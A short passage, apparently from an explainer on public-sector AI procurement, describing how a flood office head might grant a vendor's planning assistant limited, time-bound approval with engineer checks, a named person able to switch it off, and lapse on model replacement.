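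The official can also approve less than the vendor asked for. The head of the flood office might allow the assistant to draft boat and truck plans until the end of December, provided an engineer confirms every bridge limit. The approval should name the person who can switch the assistant off during a flood, and it should lapse if the vendor replaces the model.
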